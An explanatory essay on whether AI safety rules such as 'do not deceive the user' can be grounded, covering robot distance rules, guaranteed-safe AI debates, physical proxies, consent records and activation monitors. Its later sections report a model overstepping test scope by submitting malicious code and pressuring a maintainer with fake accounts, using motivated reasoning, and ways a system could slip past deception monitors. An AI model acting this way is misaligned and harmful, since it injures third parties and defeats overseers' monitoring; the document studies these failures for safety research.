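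Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest setting T to the probability that the object is a person. At a probability of 0.9, the minimum distance becomes 2.76 m, which is 16 cm too short if the object is a person and 1.44 m longer than necessary if it is a machine. For a safety proof, T should stay at 1 until the system has ruled out a person with enough confidence. A learned classifier would need the same kind of evidence as the speed probe, especially on how often it misses people in unusual poses, clothing or lighting.

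The standards make the decision easier by limiting who can be near the robot. ISO applies its general standard to people aged 14 and over, and ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from access by the public or non-working adults. But Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots among their examples. A home may contain a crawling baby, a running child or someone asleep under a blanket.

A better detector would not settle every case. A thermal camera may classify a prosthetic arm as a machine, although most people would want the robot to keep its distance from the arm. A shop-window dummy looks like a person but can't be hurt. Someone has to decide how the rule applies to prosthetic arms and dummies before anyone can label examples of them for a detector.

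The rule still treats a person only as a body that the arm must not hit. It doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants, so it avoids the dispute over whether a specification can describe human psychology. The required distance is the same for a worker reaching for a part in the gripper and one tripping towards it. When a task brings people closer than that, the standards allow a second method, which limits the arm's force and pressure, regardless of intent, so that contact does not injure them.

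## Safety rules about persons, harm and intentions

The distance rule for robot arms has one term without a unit of measurement, "human", and a cautious engineer can treat any object that might be a person as one. Rules for AI systems that talk to people depend on several such terms. "Do not deceive the user" is a useful test case because it is short and each part requires a different kind of evidence.

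### What a checker would have to track

On a common definition, a speaker deceives someone by trying to make them believe something that the speaker takes to be false. Suppose a bank's AI assistant is helping Maya open an account that is free for three months and then costs £12 a month. She asks about fees, and the assistant replies, "You won't pay anything this month." The reply is true, but it may leave her thinking that the account is free. Whether it breaks the rule depends on four things:

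| What the checker has to know | In Maya's case | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Whether she is a customer or an employee testing the system | A login, and user traits read from activations | Tests of whether models have a general concept of a person |
| What the user believes | Whether she already knows about the later fee | Experiments on belief tracking in short stories | Tests on real conversations |
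| What is true | The fee from the fourth month | The bank's price list | A source for facts that nobody has recorded |
| What the speaker intends | Whether the assistant is trying to hide the fee | Probes for the wishes and motives of people in texts | Reliable labels for a model's own intentions |

Some of the evidence on user traits comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models in pairs. One model describes a set of activations in text, the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions mentioned traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the context. Such traits could help with the second item, since an accountant is more likely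 than a teenager to suspect a later fee.

The belief experiments are the strongest of the four because swapping activations changed models' answers in the predicted way. But the stories in those experiments state what each character saw or believed, whereas nothing in Maya's conversation shows whether she read the price list last week. Researchers could get labels for real users by asking them afterwards what they expect to pay, then test whether a probe predicts those answers better than the conversation text alone.

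Intention is the hardest item to label. The probes for wishes and motives were trained on texts that state or imply what a person wants, but here the intention is the model's own. Researchers can create known cases by instructing a model to hide the fee, but a probe trained on these may detect only deception that follows an instruction. The checker must also account for what the assistant takes to be true, because a wrong fee taken from an outdated price list is a mistake, not a lie.

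A specification is grounded when every term in it has a reading that reliably tracks what the term refers to, including in new conditions. The deception rule needs all four readings to be correct, so errors accumulate. If each reading were correct 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be correct only 81% of the time.

### Consequences that no physical model predicts

Checking only the physical effects of an AI system's actions would avoid these difficulties, but Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that it would miss much of the danger, because unforeseen consequences affect the human social world as much as the physical one. The bank's assistant, for example, has almost no direct physical effect. A guardrail that can veto any harmful output therefore has to forecast how people will respond.

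According to Worden, this is hard because theories of human behaviour tend to lack three features of physical theories. Physicists know roughly where a theory applies. For example, they know that Newton's laws hold at speeds far below that of light. Physical theories also explain many observations with few assumptions, and they usually predict what will happen next. Many theories of human behaviour, by contrast, imply that individual behaviour is unpredictable.

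Worden's proposed solution is less convincing than his diagnosis. He wants engineers to build the world model from conventional software instead of neural networks, because he thinks they can't infer from a passed test how a network will handle any other case. This claim is too strong, since testing a random sample of cases from actual use puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, as in the calculation for the speed probe, although the limit no longer holds if conditions change or someone searches for failures. Worden also holds that language models have only patterns of words and no facts, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which researchers located and changed a model's record of what a character believes.

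Zhang and colleagues propose modelling physical and social dynamics together. For n people or other agents, their world state consists of:

- the physical environment
- a physical state for each agent, such as position and speed
- a social state for each agent, such as beliefs and goals
- a social relation for each ordered pair of agents, such as how far one trusts the other

An office with ten people then has 1 + 10 + 10 + 90 = 111 components, of which 100 are social. A single transition function T(s′ | s) gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state s. Zhang and colleagues reject the simpler option of separate functions for physics and people because the two affect each other. For example, a stressed driver brakes differently, and the resulting traffic jam stresses other drivers.

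They also expect the social part of T to vary with context. A promise may increase trust in one culture or relationship but not in another, while a dropped cup falls at the same rate in either. This is a good reason to doubt that a social model tested in one setting will work in another.

The proposal is a framework with no trained model. It has a place for Maya's belief about the fee but no method for filling it in, so a joint model would still need the readings in the table above.

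### The LessWrong dispute

Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued on the forum LessWrong about whether the approach can deal with human psychology at all. Supporters rely on sound overapproximation, which means a model may be vague but is never wrong. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be sound without giving the exact value.

One supporter illustrated this with viruses. Predicting how ill a virus will make someone would require an impossibly detailed simulation of the body. A cautious check could instead compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it enter a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

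The supporters said their approach suited AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A critic asked in response how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. This critic broadly agreed with another, who had dismissed the idea that anyone could find bounds that are both sound and informative. For example, "After reading this message, Maya may believe anything" is sound but uninformative, because it applies equally to honest and dishonest messages.

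Supporters propose several ways to do without a model of psychology. The most important is to restrict the approach to tasks with physical or formal specifications. They do not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They recommend it for software, power grids and supply chains, where people matter mainly in aggregate.

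The total behavior of many people is easier to predict than the behavior of one person because individual differences average out. Suppose each household's electricity use has a standard deviation as large as its mean. If households vary independently, the total use of N households has a relative standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 100% for one household and 0.1% for a million. The calculation fails when people act together, as when viewers switch on their kettles at half-time in a football match.

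Another defence limits how much an AI system can communicate. If a task has exactly one correct answer and a verifier can prove it, the AI system can only give that answer or decline. With k acceptable answers plus the option to decline, its choice carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits of information:

| Task | Possible outputs | Information in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One provably correct timetable | 2 | 1 bit |
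| 1,000 acceptable timetables | 1,001 | about 10 bits |
| A 100-word reply with two options for each word | about 10³⁰ | 100 bits |

An AI system limited to a one-bit answer, such as yes or no, can't compose a message that exploits a person's hopes or fears, and the limit works without any theory of those hopes and fears. But it doesn't restrict the consequences of the answer. The system can refuse to approve a reactor's shutdown plan with one bit, and if it answers a thousand such questions, it can send up to a thousand bits. Ordinary conversation can't be limited this way because its value depends on having many possible replies.

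The supporters also point out that a specification can list just the states the system must avoid, rather than everything people want, and a simpler backup controller can take over before the system reaches one. This works when the state is defined by a voltage or a distance, but for deception the state to avoid is a person holding a false belief, so the original problem remains.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. The critic who dismissed informative bounds complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. The critic who asked about human psychology wanted to know how much economically valuable work would still be possible under the restriction. Supporters reply that many narrow applications could add up to a lot, and that securing software and infrastructure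 would reduce the damage any rogue AI system could do. That is a reasonable case for the approach, but the deception rule would still need other methods.

### Physical proxies for harm

One such method replaces a social term with something a sensor can measure. "Do not harm anyone" might become "Keep the force below 50 newtons". A verifier can check compliance with the second rule, and the evidence on force and speed in learned models is relevant to it.

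A 50-newton force limit fails as a proxy for preventing harm when a person's heart stops. Chest compressions take several hundred newtons and can break ribs, so a care robot that obeyed the limit would let the person die. The same movement with the same force would be an assault on a healthy person. The limit also doesn't prevent harms that take far less than 50 newtons, such as a robot handing someone the wrong pills.

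An engineer could add an exception for people without a pulse, which is also measurable. But some patients have refused resuscitation in advance. Two patients can have identical bodies and heart traces but opposite wishes, so no physical measurement, however accurate, can distinguish them, and better probes for force or pulse would not improve the rule in such cases.

Factories can use force limits as a proxy for harm because a robot arm's work there doesn't require it to press hard on anyone. The proxy is safe as long as that is true of the task, and someone has to check this for each new use.

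Deception has no obvious physical proxy, though it has textual ones. The bank could require that every reply about fees contain the figure "£12". A program can check this perfectly, but an assistant could comply and still mislead customers by putting the figure at the end of a long paragraph about overdrafts.

### Cautious bounds

A checker can also keep the social term and allow for uncertainty about it. Worden suggests that theories of human behaviour should give broad probabilities, which would lead a guardrail to block more actions. The size of the increase depends on how the guardrail combines the theories.

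In an invented example, the bank blocks any reply with more than a 1% chance of misleading the customer. It considers three theories about how Maya will take the reply:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that she is misled |
|---|---|---|
| She reads carefully and asks about later months | 90% | 0.1% |
| She skims the reply | 9% | 2% |
| She stops reading once the account sounds free | 1% | 50% |

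The average chance is 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.50% = 0.77%, so the guardrail allows the reply. If the third theory had a probability of 2% and the first 89%, the average would be 1.27% and the guardrail would block it. The decision therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in the third theory's probability, which the bank has little means of measuring. A guardrail that assumed the worst theory would avoid this problem, but it would block almost every reply, since some customer could misread nearly anything.

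The walking speed in the robot rule is a better bound because bodies limit how fast people move, and researchers can time them. No comparable limit exists on what someone may conclude from a sentence. However, the bank can ask about customers in general instead of about Maya. It could restrict the assistant to a list of approved replies about fees and test each one on a random sample of customers. If 1,000 customers read a reply and none of them misunderstands the fee, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar customers would.

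This gives an informative bound on a social outcome without a theory of psychology. The bound holds only for the tested wording and for similar customers in a similar situation, so the method suits a form better than a conversation. It also measures misunderstanding, which can happen without intent to deceive.

### Records such as signed consent

A signed document can establish that the patient has refused resuscitation, which no sensor can do. More generally, a rule can define a social term by referring to a record. "Do not operate without consent" becomes "Do not operate unless the patient has signed a form for this operation and has not withdrawn it". If the signature is digital, a program can verify that it belongs to the patient and that nobody has changed the form since it was signed.

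Records suit the guaranteed-safe approach well. Supporters on LessWrong stress that the approach's proofs would let people who don't trust each other check the same property independently, which is possible for a signature but not for a feeling. The world model also needs to track only whether the document exists, which is far easier than tracking a state of mind.

A recorded signature is only evidence of consent. A patient may sign under pressure or without understanding the form, and an unconscious patient can't sign. A patient may also say "stop" after signing, and a checker that reads only the database would miss it. An AI system that needs signatures before it can proceed also has a reason to persuade patients to sign, and the harder it tries, the less reliable their signatures are as evidence of consent.

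The bank would have a better record if, before opening the account, it required Maya to type in what she will pay in the fourth month as well as sign. If she types "£12", she has at least seen the figure and connected it with the right month. The rule "Never open an account until the customer has entered the correct later fee" is precise enough for a verifier to prove that the software follows it. It prevents this particular deception as long as the assistant can't fill in the answer for her or alter the log.

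Worden's work on conversation suggests a broader version of this idea. Linguists use the term "common ground" for the facts that both speakers believe they share, including facts about each other, such as "she knows that there is a fee". Worden has built a model in conventional software that keeps a list of these facts and updates it with every utterance. A checker could use the list to see what the assistant had told Maya and what she had acknowledged. But Worden notes that two speakers' versions of the common ground may differ and that people are often wrong about what others think, so the list would show only what each side should have understood.

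Records cover only what someone thought to record in advance. Each record replaces part of "do not deceive" with a narrower rule about fees, risks or side effects. An assistant that talks about everything would need endlessly many records.

### Asking the model whether an action is harmful

Developers can rely on what a model has learned about a concept instead of writing a definition. The simplest way is to ask the model, before it acts, whether the action would harm anyone. A security incident in 2026 shows why a model that answers this question well may still behave badly.

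In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During the tests, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of the 43 runs.

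Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and varied how much evidence the model had that its target was a real person outside the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they gave this answer, although for some of them the gap between their answers and their behaviour depended on how the researchers worded the question.

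This evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show what the models' activations contained. But it fits some of the probing experiments, where a concept could be read from a model but had little effect on its output. A rule that relied on the model's grasp of "harm" to guide its actions would have failed in these cases.

A separate program that put the question to the model and blocked the action whenever the answer was "harmful" might have done better. It would have stopped many of the simulated attacks but been much less useful in the original incident. With little added evidence, Mythos 5 more often failed to call the attack harmful, and it frequently inferred on poor grounds that the target was part of the exercise. For example, it often concluded that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a configuration file for AI coding tools, although human programmers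 use such files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it makes monitoring harder. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may accept both the excuse and the plan.

### Monitors that read activations

Reading the activations could reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Reward hacking is also easier to label than deception, because researchers can often check the code for cheating.

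Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. However, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

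Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain how models work to research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This change makes sense for monitoring, where a partly understood signal can still be useful. It also means that neither team is likely to soon define "intends to deceive" in terms of a model's mechanisms precisely enough for a proof.

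Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 95 deceptive replies and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second check that uses more resources, but the assistant would be very frustrating to use if each alarm blocked the reply.

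Using the monitor as the specification is riskier still. The rule then becomes "Do not send a reply that the monitor flags", and a system can satisfy it by finding deceptive replies that the monitor misses. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each deceptive draft and the system can try again after each rejection, the chance that at least one of 20 such drafts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Training a model against the monitor could gradually have the same effect by favouring activations that the probe doesn't detect.

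The bank could reduce this risk by stopping the assistant after the first alarm and passing the conversation to an employee. It could also keep one monitor out of training and compare its readings with what customers later say they understood. Requiring Maya to type in the amount would still be the better safeguard for the later fee, because it works even when the monitor fails to detect the assistant's intention.
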